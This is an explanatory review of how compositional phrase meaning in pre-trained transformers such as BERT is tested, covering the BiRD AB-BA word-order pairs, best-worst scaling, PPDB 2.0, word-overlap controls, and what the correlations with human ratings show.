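# Compositionality of phrase meaning in pre-trained transformer models: how it is tested and what the tests have found

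## What it means for a model to compose phrase meaning

In linguistics, composition means combining the meanings of words into the meaning of a larger expression, in a way that depends on how the words are put together. For example, "law school" and "school law" contain the same two words, but a law school is a place where people study law, while school law is the body of law that governs schools. English speakers usually understand such phrases without effort, even the first time they see them. A language model composes the meaning of a phrase if its internal representation of the phrase, or its behaviour, reflects what the words mean together and not only which words are present.

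Swapping the words in a phrase changes its meaning more in some cases than in others. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) lists pairs of phrases that people rated for similarity in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. "Law school" and "school law" scored 0.382, "arms control" and "control arms" 0.473, and "adult female" and "female adult" 0.812. A model that composes roughly as people do should therefore represent "law school" and "school law" quite differently, and "adult female" and "female adult" similarly, even though both phrases in each pair contain the same words.

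### The principle of compositionality

The idea is much older than language models. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, trace precedents to the logician Gottlob Frege and the modern form to Richard Montague, who around 1970 analyzed English with the tools used for the artificial languages of logic. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, gives what he calls the standard, theory-neutral version, in which the meaning of a complex expression is a function of the meanings of its parts and how they combine, and, tacitly, of nothing else. In Nefdt and Potts's example, "the kitten sleeps quietly", "the" and "kitten" combine into one meaning, "sleeps" and "quietly" combine into another, and these two combine into the meaning of the sentence.

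The main argument for compositionality is that people understand expressions they have never met before. They can hardly have memorized the meanings of these expressions, so they presumably work them out from the parts. Similarly, anyone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally also understand "the dog is awake".

Montague's formal version makes it easier to see what the principle leaves open. Write m(x) for the meaning of x, and let F be a rule of grammar that builds a phrase out of two parts. Compositionality then requires an operation G on meanings such that

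m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

If F is the rule that puts one noun in front of another, "law school" means G(m(law), m(school)) and "school law" means G(m(school), m(law)). These meanings can differ only if G treats its two arguments differently. Addition does not, so adding two word vectors cannot distinguish the phrases. The equation doesn't specify G, but for English noun pairs G can't be very simple. A law school teaches law and a book thief steals books, yet neither teaching nor stealing appears in the words "law" and "book" or in the rule that combines the nouns.

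Without further conditions, the principle excludes almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, revised 2025) reviews the proofs. Theo Janssen showed in 1983 that practically any assignment of meanings to expressions can be made compositional if one may replace the grammar rules. Wlodek Zadrozny showed in 1994 that one can instead keep the expressions and replace their meanings with more abstract ones from which the old meanings are recoverable. Nefdt and Potts add that the existence of a compositional analysis is no reason to prefer it. One could construct such an analysis for the idiom "pull strings", for example, but it might still be a bad account of how the idiom works.

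A language model that receives only the words "law school" computes its internal representation from those words and their order by a fixed calculation. Some function from the parts to the whole therefore always exists, so every such model is compositional in the bare sense. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, also call the general definition underspecified and choose a narrower one that they can measure. A test that a model could fail must similarly restrict which functions count or set a standard that the result must meet.

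### Where a transformer might hold the meaning of a phrase

Transformers are the type of neural network that underlies today's large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, or list of numbers. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which much of the research on phrases has used, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 768 numbers in each vector. It adds a second vector to each token's starting vector to encode the token's position. When a phrase is the whole input, only these position vectors initially distinguish "law school" from "school law".

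The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the standard version of BERT, and every layer puts out one new vector per token. Information moves between tokens by a mechanism called attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe a simplified form of it, in which the new vector for token i is a weighted sum of the vectors of the tokens around it:

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ

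Here xⱼ is the current vector of token j, and the weight αᵢⱼ is larger the more similar token j is to token i. In a real transformer, learned matrices first transform the vectors, so training can shape both which tokens get a high weight and what information passes between them. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel. In their example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" draws heavily on the vectors for "chicken" and "road", the two things "it" could refer to. Similarly, the vector for "school" in "law school" takes in some information from "law". The tests are meant to establish whether this mixing amounts to composition or only leaves traces of one word in the vector of the other.

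Developers set all these weights by pre-training the model to predict text. GPT-type models predict the next token and cannot attend to later ones, so the vector at "law" in "law school" cannot contain information from "school". BERT instead fills in blanks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, explain that training picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides or alters most of them, and adjusts the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides. Neither task includes a target for the meaning of a phrase. Composing phrases well could improve a model's predictions, but training does not specify where the model should represent the phrase's meaning.

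The closest thing to a summary of the input is the vector at the CLS token, a special token that BERT-type models add to it. BERT was also pre-trained to predict from this vector whether two pieces of text were adjacent in the original document, so the vector tends to hold information about the whole input. But this task is very different from training the vector to represent two-word phrases. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, keeps the token but was pre-trained without this task.

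Older designs, such as tree-structured networks, had a fixed place for phrases. A tree-structured network computes a vector for "red apples" from "red" and "apples", then uses it to build the next larger unit, so the phrase's vector can be read off directly. A transformer can route information between any two parts of the input, but it may still learn to work in a tree-like way. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) trained eight small transformers to turn sentences or strings of commands into formal outputs, and seven became more tree-like during training. When they used BERT's kind of training task instead, the extracted trees came no closer to real grammar. The models had two to six layers and little training data, so the result shows that a transformer can build phrases step by step but is weak evidence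 about whether BERT does.

A tester therefore has to choose which tokens and which layer to examine, and whether to present the phrase alone or inside a sentence. Yu and Ettinger tested five kinds of phrase vector in every layer and in both settings, which gives 120 candidate representations of a phrase for BERT's 12 layers. A poor score from one candidate is weak evidence that the model does not compose phrase meaning, since the information may be elsewhere.

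### Two measures: cosine and correlation

Once there is a vector for each phrase, the usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For u and (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. Doubling a vector leaves the cosine unchanged because the cosine depends only on direction.

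Jurafsky and Martin note that in the final layer of BERT and similar models, even two randomly chosen words can have a cosine quite close to 1, because all the vectors tend to point in similar directions. Researchers call this anisotropy. A cosine of 0.96 between transformer vectors therefore does not mean that they have almost the same meaning.

Testers get around part of the problem by asking whether cosines rise and fall with human ratings across many pairs, and ignoring how high they are. The Pearson correlation measures this. With x for the ratings, y for the cosines, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

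r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

The value runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose that people rate three pairs of phrases 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and that a model's cosines for the same pairs are 0.90, 0.96 and 0.93. The ratings differ from their average by −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the cosines differ from theirs by −0.03, 0.03 and 0. The products add up to 0.009, the denominator is √(0.18 × 0.0018) = 0.018, and r = 0.5. If the last two cosines changed places, r would be exactly 1, even though every cosine would still be 0.90 or more and none would be near the human rating it goes with. (Three pairs are of course far too few for a real test.)

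### Four questions under one name

Researchers have used "compositionality" for at least four different properties of a model, and much apparent disagreement comes from this.

Yu and Ettinger tested whether phrase vectors match human judgements of meaning beyond what word content explains. They correlated cosines between phrase vectors with human ratings, first over a full set of phrase pairs and then over pairs with the same words, such as "law school" and "school law". If the correlation remains in the second case, the vectors reflect something about how the words combine. The test doesn't depend on the form of the function G, because it compares the vectors with what people think the phrases mean.

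Liu and Neubig asked whether the vector of a phrase can be predicted from the vectors of its parts, without using human judgements. They fit a simple function to many phrases and measure the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the predicted vector and the actual one. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, apply a version of this test to sentences, words and knowledge graphs. They use addition to predict the vectors of unseen combinations of attributes, then check how close the predictions are to the actual vectors.

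A third question is whether a model distinguishes phrases whose meaning comes from their parts from idioms, whose meaning does not. For example, "cats and dogs" refers to animals in "I own cats and dogs" but not in "it's raining cats and dogs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate by the linguist Ray Jackendoff that English has around 25,000 idioms. A model whose phrase vectors were all perfectly predictable from their parts would do very well by the previous standard but badly by this one, because it would treat idioms like all other phrases.

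The last question is whether the model draws the right conclusions from a phrase. For example, a red car is a vehicle and a red vehicle, while a small elephant is an animal but not a small animal. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested language models on such inferences in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, examining both the models' answers and their internal vectors.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that represented every phrase as the sum of its two word vectors would have phrase vectors that could be predicted without error, but it would give "law school" and "school law" the same vector. Real models show milder versions of this. Liu and Neubig found that the phrase vectors of BERT and three similar models were fairly predictable from their parts, but a phrase's predictability was at most weakly correlated with how compositional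 people judged it to be. The highest rank correlation (which compares orderings instead of values) was 0.19, for RoBERTa's CLS token, and for BERT's CLS token it was about zero.

A model's answers can also fail to reflect information in its internal vectors. Dhar and colleagues tested small open models released in 2023 and 2024. The internal vectors carried information about the right inference at rates consistently above chance, but the answers varied widely between versions of the same model. On one dataset, Meta's LLaMA 2 scored 78 out of 100 in its basic form and 18 after training to follow instructions.

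Correct answers don't show how the model arrived at them. Nefdt and Potts distinguish a system that carries out compositional steps from one whose inputs and outputs merely look as if it did. People may well have memorised "better late than never" as a whole, and a model may have done the same with a phrase as common as "law school". Nefdt and Potts think that large language models carry out the steps in at least some instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open, and points out that if the models don't carry out these steps, they would count against the old argument that understanding new sentences requires composition.

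So whether BERT composes phrase meaning depends on what "composes" means. If it means that a simple function of the parts predicts BERT's phrase vectors fairly well, Liu and Neubig's results support the claim. But Yu and Ettinger found little evidence for the claim if it means that those vectors match human judgements when the two phrases being compared contain the same words.

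## Human ratings of how close two phrases are in meaning

To compare a model's phrase vectors with human judgement, researchers need phrase pairs that people have rated. Mitchell and Lapata (2010) made an early set of 324 pairs, divided equally between adjective-noun phrases, noun-noun phrases and verbs with objects. Phrases paired at random are nearly always unrelated, so they built equal numbers of pairs that they expected to be close in meaning (such as "vast amount" and "large quantity"), middling, and distant (such as "practical difficulty" and "cold air"). Volunteers then rated the pairs from 1 to 7. The volunteers didn't agree very well, with the rank correlation between one volunteer's ratings and those of the rest of the group averaging slightly over 0.5.

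In *Domain and Function* (2013), Peter Turney tested phrase meaning without human ratings. He used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to generate 2,180 multiple-choice questions about which word means the same as a phrase. For "dog house" the right answer is "kennel", and the wrong ones include "dog", "house", "canine" and "dwelling". A simple model that adds the two word vectors and picks the closest option was right 50.1% of the time when Turney excluded the phrase's own words as answers. When he allowed them, the model chose them so often that its accuracy fell to 2.5%, far below the 14% expected from guessing.

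Neither set contains human ratings for pairs like "law school" and "school law", which have the same words in opposite order. Asaadi, Mohammad and Kiritchenko call these AB-BA pairs and collected ratings for 410 of them in *Big BiRD* (2019). Their dataset is called BiRD, for Bigram Relatedness Dataset (a bigram is a sequence of two words). Yu and Ettinger used it to test BERT and similar models, and *Towards Equipping Transformer with the Ability of Systematic Compositionality* (2023) used it three years later.

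### Choosing the pairs in BiRD

Asaadi and colleagues first searched the English Wikipedia for adjective-noun and noun-noun phrases that also occur in the opposite order. They kept a pair only if both orders were noun phrases and appeared more than 30 times. This gave 4,095 AB-BA pairs, and they used the more frequent phrase in each pair as the target.

They then looked for other partners for each target. WordNet supplied synonyms, broader and narrower terms, and terms for parts and wholes. Most partners came from a phrase table, a list that a machine translation system uses to match English expressions with French ones. Two English expressions that match the same French one are co-aligned. They are often synonyms, but they may also be loosely related, or even unrelated because the matching is automatic. The researchers wanted this variety because a useful benchmark needs pairs at every level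 of closeness.

Finally, they kept only targets with at least two partners besides the reversed phrase, and removed obscure terms by hand. That left 410 targets and 3,345 pairs, about eight per target. "Average person", for example, is paired with "ordinary citizen", "person average" and "country". The partner is a single word in 1,718 pairs, slightly more than half of BiRD.

### Best-worst scaling

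People are inconsistent when asked to give ratings as numbers. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people use a nine-point scale to rate how positive or negative 3,207 words and short phrases were. When the same person rated the same item twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

Best-worst scaling replaces the number with a comparison. In BiRD, each rater saw four pairs at a time and marked the one closest in meaning and the one least close. Suppose the four are:

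- average person / ordinary citizen
- average person / person average
- law school / school law
- average person / country

When a rater sees four phrase pairs and marks the closest and the least close in meaning, those two answers determine five of the six comparisons between the pairs, and only the order of the middle two is unknown.

A pair's score comes from counting these answers over many sets of four:

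s = (times marked closest − times marked least close) / times shown

This runs from −1 to 1, and (s + 1)/2 rescales it to run from 0 to 1. If raters saw "law school / school law" 64 times, marked it closest 10 times and least close 25 times, then s = −15/64 = −0.234 and the final score is 0.383. (These counts are invented, but the published score is 0.382.)

Asaadi and colleagues arranged the pairs into 6,690 sets of four, with each pair in about eight different sets, and asked for answers from eight people for each set. They told raters to pay attention to word order and to compare the closest meanings when a term had several. About 2% of the questions had known answers, and the researchers discarded all answers from anyone who got more than 30% of these wrong. They obtained 57,482 responses from 427 people.

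To check the scores, they randomly split the responses to each set into two halves, computed the scores separately from each half, and correlated the results. The average correlation over 100 such splits, called the split-half reliability, was 0.937, so repeating the whole exercise with new raters would give nearly the same scores. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.5 in Mitchell and Lapata's study, which measures how well single raters agree. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling and rating scales more fairly, by collecting equal numbers of responses with both. For phrases, best-worst scaling had a reliability of 0.98 and the rating scale 0.94. The gap was much wider for some complicated phrases, such as positive phrases containing a negation (0.79 against 0.17). They measured sentiment, though, and nobody has run the same comparison on BiRD's pairs.

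BiRD's scores measure how close two phrases are in meaning compared with the other pairs in the dataset. In each response, raters pick one closest and one least close pair, so the scores must average about 0.5 whatever pairs the dataset contains. A score of 0.5 means that raters marked a pair closest as often as least close, and a pair's score would fall if the researchers compared it with closer pairs.

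### Most AB-BA pairs score high

The scores differ considerably depending on where the partner phrase came from. The standard deviation in the last column measures how far scores typically lie from their mean.

| Partner of the target phrase | Pairs | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in opposite order | 410 | 0.669 | 0.118 |
| WordNet synonym | 88 | 0.640 | 0.194 |
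| WordNet broader or narrower term | 269 | 0.550 | 0.177 |
| WordNet part or whole | 37 | 0.453 | 0.193 |
| Co-aligned term from the phrase table | 2,541 | 0.463 | 0.189 |

Surprisingly, raters judged AB-BA pairs (first row) to be closer in meaning on average than a phrase and its dictionary synonym, even though the instructions had warned them about word order. "Law school / school law" is quite unusual, scoring 2.4 standard deviations below the AB-BA mean. "Adult female / female adult", at 0.812, is much more typical.

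Turney had expected the opposite. To test whether models notice word order, he reversed one phrase in each of Mitchell and Lapata's pairs and assumed that people would give every new pair the lowest rating. His pairs differed from BiRD's in that many of the reversed phrases, such as "majority great", are not normal English. He also predicted that real ratings would depend heavily on the instructions, because people tend to correct a wrongly ordered phrase in their heads. Still, BiRD shows that it's risky to assume such ratings instead of collecting them.

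The way Asaadi and colleagues selected the pairs probably explains part of this result. If both orders are established noun phrases, they may well be two ways of saying the same thing, like "ageing population" and "population ageing". The instruction to compare the closest meanings must also have raised some scores. So the mean of 0.669 applies to phrases that people use in both orders. Reversing an arbitrary English phrase would often produce nonsense or a phrase much further from the original in meaning.

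This means that a model isn't wrong to give most AB-BA pairs similar vectors, but it has to identify the exceptions. The human scores for these pairs lie fairly close together, so the same amount of noise in the ratings matters more than in the full dataset. If the noise is as large for AB-BA pairs as for the others, a rough calculation puts their split-half reliability a little over 0.8. That is still too high for noisy ratings to explain a model's correlation of zero with the human scores.

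### Relatedness is broader than similarity

The scores are also high because raters were asked how related two phrases are, rather than how similar. Two things are similar if they share properties or belong to the same category, and related if their meanings are closely connected in any way. In an example from *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014), "car" is similar to "bike" but only related to "petrol". Asaadi and colleagues chose to ask about relatedness partly because it includes similarity and partly because of evidence that the brain organizes information by theme. Yu and Ettinger describe BiRD's scores as similarity scores, but a high score may only mean that two phrases concern the same subject.

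A law school and school law are very different things, but both have to do with law and education. A rater could reasonably score the two phrases very low for similarity, but not for relatedness. A model that places them moderately close together may therefore match relatedness ratings well and similarity ratings badly.

Raters confuse similarity with relatedness unless the instructions separate them. For WordSim-353, an older set of word pairs, raters gave a "similarity score" on a scale whose top was defined as "very closely related". Hill and colleagues point out that "coffee" and "cup" got 6.8 out of 10, more than "car" and "train". Phrases have the same problem. In *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back*, Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015) noticed that the highest-rated noun-noun pair in Mitchell and Lapata's set was "television set" and "television programme".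 Two of them rated all the pairs again by whether one phrase could replace the other. For noun-noun pairs, the rank correlation between the new and old ratings was only 0.38. A model's score on such a set can therefore change a lot with the wording of the question.

### How far word content alone goes

Asaadi and colleagues also tested some very simple models on BiRD. These use static word vectors, which means that each word has one fixed vector whatever words surround it. They combined the vectors of a phrase's two words with a basic operation and correlated the resulting cosines with the human scores. The best vectors came from fastText, a set trained on a large collection of web pages and Wikipedia:

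| How the phrase vector is made | Correlation with BiRD |
|---|---|
| Add the two word vectors | 0.601 |
| Use only the first word (the modifier) | 0.495 |
| Use only the second word (the head noun) | 0.403 |
| Multiply the vectors entry by entry | 0.328 |

Addition ignores word order, so it gives every AB-BA pair a cosine of exactly 1. It still reaches a correlation of 0.601 on the full dataset, and scoring these pairs as identical probably helps, since people rate most of them above average. A transformer whose phrase vectors reach 0.6 on the full dataset therefore does no better than adding fixed word vectors.

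It's odd that the modifier alone does better than the head noun, because the head noun usually determines what kind of thing a phrase refers to (a law school is a school). Asaadi and colleagues got the best results from weighted sums that gave the modifier 70% or 80% of the weight, and they left the reason open.

The poor result for multiplication conflicts with Mitchell and Lapata's experiments, where multiplication beat addition for all three kinds of phrase, for example by 0.49 to 0.39 on noun-noun pairs. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that the difference between relatedness and similarity might explain the conflict. The word vectors are at least as likely a cause, which makes the result weaker evidence against multiplication itself. Turney points out that entry-by-entry multiplication only makes sense for vectors without negative numbers, since two strongly negative entries multiply to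 a strongly positive one. Mitchell and Lapata built their vectors to avoid this, but fastText vectors contain many negative entries.

### PPDB 2.0, where a formula supplies the scores

BiRD is too small for uses such as training a paraphrase classifier. The usual alternative is the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), which contains over 100 million pairs found automatically through translations. For example, "put in prison" and "incarcerated" both match the German word "festgenommen" in translated texts, so the database lists them as possible paraphrases.

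Many of these candidates are bad. In *PPDB 2.0*, Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues had people rate all the candidates for 100 phrases from Wikipedia on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 4% averaged 4 or more. The database was too large to rate by hand, so they collected five ratings each for 26,455 pairs and fitted a regression model that predicts the rating from 209 features of a pair. On phrases the model had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 for the scores in the first version of the database.

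That is a large improvement, but a PPDB 2.0 score is still only an estimate of how people would rate a pair. The top-scoring paraphrase for "berries" is "strawberries", which is a kind of berry, not a synonym. Yu and Ettinger tested whether a classifier can tell paraphrases from random phrases, and they took their positive examples from this database, so some of those examples are likely to be mislabeled.

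The formula's features are a more serious problem for studying composition. According to the supplement to *PPDB 2.0*, they include the number of words the two phrases share, several measures of spelling similarity, and the cosine between word vectors. Word overlap can influence the score directly, so a model that relies on overlap may agree with PPDB 2.0 for that reason alone.

A small part of the database has human ratings and little word overlap between paired phrases. Wieting and colleagues removed pairs in which half or more of the shorter phrase's words had a match in the other phrase. They then had five people rate each of 3,000 remaining pairs and kept the 1,260 on which raters agreed most. At least one phrase in each pair has three or more words, so this set can't replace BiRD for testing how two words combine.

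## Removing shared words as a clue

Phrases that share words are usually closer in meaning than phrases that don't. For example, "law school" has more to do with "law student" than with "cold air". A model can therefore agree fairly well with human ratings just by registering which words each phrase contains. Researchers call a model that does only this a bag-of-words model, because it ignores word order.

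The sum of two word vectors is such a model, and simple arithmetic shows how it benefits from word overlap, the share of words that two phrases have in common. Let a, b and c be the vectors of three unrelated words, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If one phrase consists of the first and second words and another of the first and third, the cosine between their sums is

cos(a + b, a + c) = (a · a) / (√2 · √2) = 1/2.

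The phrases share one of their two words, so their cosine is one half. It would be 1 if they shared both words and 0 if they shared neither. Real word vectors aren't at right angles to each other, so similarities between different words, such as "person" and "citizen", also affect the cosine.

Word overlap alone partly predicts the human ratings in BiRD. In the scores that Asaadi and colleagues published, the 410 AB-BA pairs average 0.669 and the other 2,935 pairs average 0.476. Based on these averages and the spread of the ratings, a rule that gives every AB-BA pair a similarity of 1 and every other pair 0 would have a correlation of 0.32 with human judgement, even though it contains no information about what any word means.

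Shared words can also help predict human ratings of sentence pairs. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, averaged fixed word vectors and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings from older sets of sentence pairs. The rank correlation was 0.689 on one widely used set (STSb) and 0.871 on another (STSS-131). An OpenAI embedding model, trained to give one vector for a whole text, reached 0.835 and 0.960, so averaging achieved most of the model's score while ignoring sentence structure. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, constructed sentences with known words and structures and found that cosines from BERT-type embedding models depend strongly on which nouns two sentences share.

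### Two controls for phrases

Yu and Ettinger built controlled tests in which every pair has the same word overlap, so overlap cannot reveal the answer. For the comparison with human ratings, they kept only BiRD's 410 AB-BA pairs (330 noun-noun and 80 adjective-noun). People rated "law school / school law" at 0.382 and "adult female / female adult" at 0.812, so to match the ratings, a model's cosine has to be lower for the first pair. Asaadi and colleagues had already recommended the low-rated pairs for this purpose, including "home run / run home" and "traffic light / light traffic".

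Their other test asks whether two phrases are paraphrases. A small classifier receives both phrase vectors and learns to answer yes or no, so it can use relations between the vectors that cosine similarity would miss. The paraphrases come from PPDB 2.0. In the uncontrolled version, which has 13,050 pairs, the non-paraphrases are drawn at random from the same database. For example, "are crucial" has "is absolutely vital" as a paraphrase and "was a matter of concern" as a non-paraphrase. A random phrase seldom shares an important word with the source phrase, so word overlap is a useful clue that a pair is a paraphrase.

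The controlled version has 11,770 pairs, each with exactly 50% word overlap. For example, "communication infrastructure" appears with "telecommunications infrastructure", which is a paraphrase, and with "data infrastructure", which isn't. Yu and Ettinger also gave each source phrase as many paraphrases as non-paraphrases. Otherwise the classifier could have learned which source phrases usually come with a paraphrase and answered without using the other phrase.

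AB-BA pairs would have been a stricter control here too, but PPDB contains too few of them to train a classifier. They are also more likely to be non-paraphrases, so the two answers would have been out of balance. If 80% of the pairs were non-paraphrases, say, a classifier could reach 80% accuracy by always answering no. (BiRD's high ratings for AB-BA pairs don't contradict this, since two phrases can be closely related without being interchangeable.)

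The 50% control leaves another word-level clue. "Telecommunications" is closer in meaning to "communication" than "data" is, so a model could often find the paraphrase by comparing only the words that differ. High accuracy would therefore be weak evidence of composition. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a classifier near chance has failed to use even the word-level clue. The noisy labels in PPDB could be partly responsible, or the classifier may have had too few examples to learn to compare two vectors. The random non-paraphrases in the uncontrolled version were also easier to reject than phrases like "data infrastructure", which share both a word and a topic with the source phrase. For these reasons, the AB-BA test is better for judging composition.

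### Why a sum cannot rank AB-BA pairs

Let a and b be the fixed vectors of two words, and let the vector of a phrase be their sum. Then

v(AB) = a + b = b + a = v(BA), so

cos(v(AB), v(BA)) = (a + b) · (a + b) / |a + b|² = 1.

Every AB-BA pair gets a cosine of 1, whatever the words are. The Pearson correlation with the ratings is then undefined, because every cosine equals the average cosine, which makes both the numerator and the denominator of the formula zero. The same happens with averaging, multiplying the vectors entry by entry, and any other operation that gives the same result in both orders. A model whose cosines correlate with the ratings on these pairs must therefore be using word order in some way.

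But using word order is not enough for composition. Suppose that a phrase vector is a weighted sum with 70% of the weight on the first word, one of the weightings that worked best for Asaadi and colleagues on the full dataset. If both word vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is c, then

cos(0.7a + 0.3b, 0.7b + 0.3a) = (0.42 + 0.58c) / (0.58 + 0.42c).

This is 0.81 for c = 0.2 and 0.92 for c = 0.6, so the weighted sum gives a higher cosine to AB-BA pairs whose two words are more similar. If people also tend to rate such pairs higher, the weighted sum will correlate positively with the ratings, even though it combines "law" and "school" in the same way as any other two words. A modest positive correlation for a transformer should therefore be compared with the weighted sum's correlation on the same 410 pairs.

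### How far a correlation should fall anyway

A model's correlation with human ratings can be lower on AB-BA pairs even if the model handles them as well as other pairs, because the ratings for AB-BA pairs are closer together and leave less variation to match. Neither Yu and Ettinger nor Asaadi and colleagues published an estimate of this effect. BiRD's figures allow a rough calculation, which is new to this report and has not been checked against the individual ratings.

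BiRD's published table gives the size, mean and standard deviation for five groups of pairs. The variance of all 3,345 ratings is the average variance within the groups, weighted by size, plus the variance between the group means. This is 0.0328 + 0.0053 = 0.0381, so the standard deviation of all the ratings is about 0.195. The standard deviation for the AB-BA pairs is 0.118, which gives a ratio of u = 0.118 / 0.195 = 0.605.

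The standard formula for a restricted range then gives the expected correlation r′ among the AB-BA pairs from the correlation r among all pairs:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The reasoning behind the formula is simple. A correlation of 0.60 means that the ratings account for 0.36 of the variance in the model's cosines, and the remaining 0.64 is scatter. With the narrower ratings, the 0.36 shrinks to 0.36 × 0.605² = 0.132, while the scatter stays at 0.64. The ratings now account for 0.132/0.772 = 0.171 of the variance, and the square root of that is 0.41. Other starting values give the following results:

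| Correlation on all of BiRD | Expected on AB-BA pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 |

So a fall from 0.60 to 0.41 would be no evidence at all that a model relies on shared words.

Noise in the ratings matters much less. BiRD's split-half reliability of 0.937 is for scores from half of the responses. Correcting for this with the Spearman-Brown formula gives 2 × 0.937/1.937 = 0.967 for the full scores, so noise makes up about 3% of the variance in the whole dataset. If AB-BA ratings are equally noisy in absolute terms, noise makes up about 9% of their smaller variance. A perfect model could then reach a correlation of at most √0.91, or about 0.95, which lowers the expected 0.41 to about 0.39.

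Chance can also produce small correlations in a sample of 410 pairs. If the true correlation were zero, the observed one would fall between about −0.10 and 0.10 in 95% of such samples. This applies to a single phrase vector chosen in advance. Yu and Ettinger's design tests 120 candidates for BERT, so about six correlations should fall outside that range even if none of the candidates has any real correlation.

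The calculation assumes that cosines rise linearly with ratings, with the same slope and scatter for AB-BA pairs as for the rest. Equal scatter is the most doubtful assumption, because comparing two phrases made of the same words removes some sources of error, such as a bad vector for a word that appears in only one of the phrases. With less scatter, the expected correlation would be higher than 0.41. The formula also assumes that pairs were selected by rating, whereas Yu and Ettinger selected them by wording.

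With these reservations, a model with a correlation of 0.60 on the full dataset should reach roughly 0.4 on the AB-BA pairs if it tracks meaning equally well in both. The effects of the narrower range, noise and chance are far too small to explain a result near zero. Yu and Ettinger's highest AB-BA correlation was a little under 0.3, which is low for a model that scores 0.60 on the full dataset but about as expected for one that scores 0.45. Each model's AB-BA correlation should therefore be compared with its own correlation on the full dataset.

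### Sentences that bag-of-words models cannot tell apart

Sentences offer more ways to rearrange the same words than two-word phrases do. With sentences, testers can also check that the control works by confirming that a bag-of-words model scores at chance. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) explain why this check is necessary in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*. In an earlier test of whether one word came before another in a sentence, a model that averages word vectors was right 70% of the time, when chance was 50%. An average contains no information about word order in the sentence, so the model must have benefited from the order in which those words usually occur.

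Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program that generates sentences from a small vocabulary in several grammatical forms, such as "the professor helped the student" and "the student was helped by the professor". They then trained probes, which are small models trained to predict some piece of information from a larger model's vectors. One probe took a sentence vector, a noun and a verb, and predicted whether the noun was the verb's agent, the one performing the action. None of the noun-verb combinations in the test had occurred in training. Another probe predicted whether a given verb was negated. For this task, the sentences included adverbs so that "not" wasn't always next to the verb it negated. Each probe had 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items.

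The models date from before BERT, but the pattern in their accuracies (in percent) is still useful:

| Sentence vector from | Do both words occur? | Which comes first? | Is the noun the agent? | Is the verb negated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| SDAE | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
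| InferSent | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

Averaged word vectors score close to 50% wherever order matters, so the control worked. The other models' vectors contain a lot of information about word order but little about who did what. A probe on InferSent's vectors can tell which of two words came first 86% of the time, but the agent probe did no better than chance. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the high scores for negation may come from simply linking "not" to the next verb. They suggest that this would also explain why the Skip-Thought version that reads in both directions did worse, since a network reading backwards reaches the verb before the negation.

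In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) tested whether InferSent could tell if one sentence follows from another. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" follows from itself, but "the man is more cheerful than the woman" contradicts it. A bag-of-words model must give both cases the same answer, so it can't get more than half of them right. In two other types of pair, which added "not" or replaced "more" with "less", each entailment also had a contradiction made of the same words. InferSent scored 84.8% on the dataset it was trained for, but between 45% and 50% on each of the three types.

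Dasgupta and colleagues traced the failure to that dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Contradictions make up a third of it but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the highest word overlap, so a model trained on it can do well by treating high overlap as a sign that the sentences don't contradict each other. When the researchers added 40,000 pairs of comparison sentences to the training data, accuracy on new comparisons rose above 99%, with no loss on the original task. The low score therefore came from the training data rather than from the type of network. But the new comparisons followed the same templates as the added ones, so the high score is little evidence of how the model would handle other constructions.

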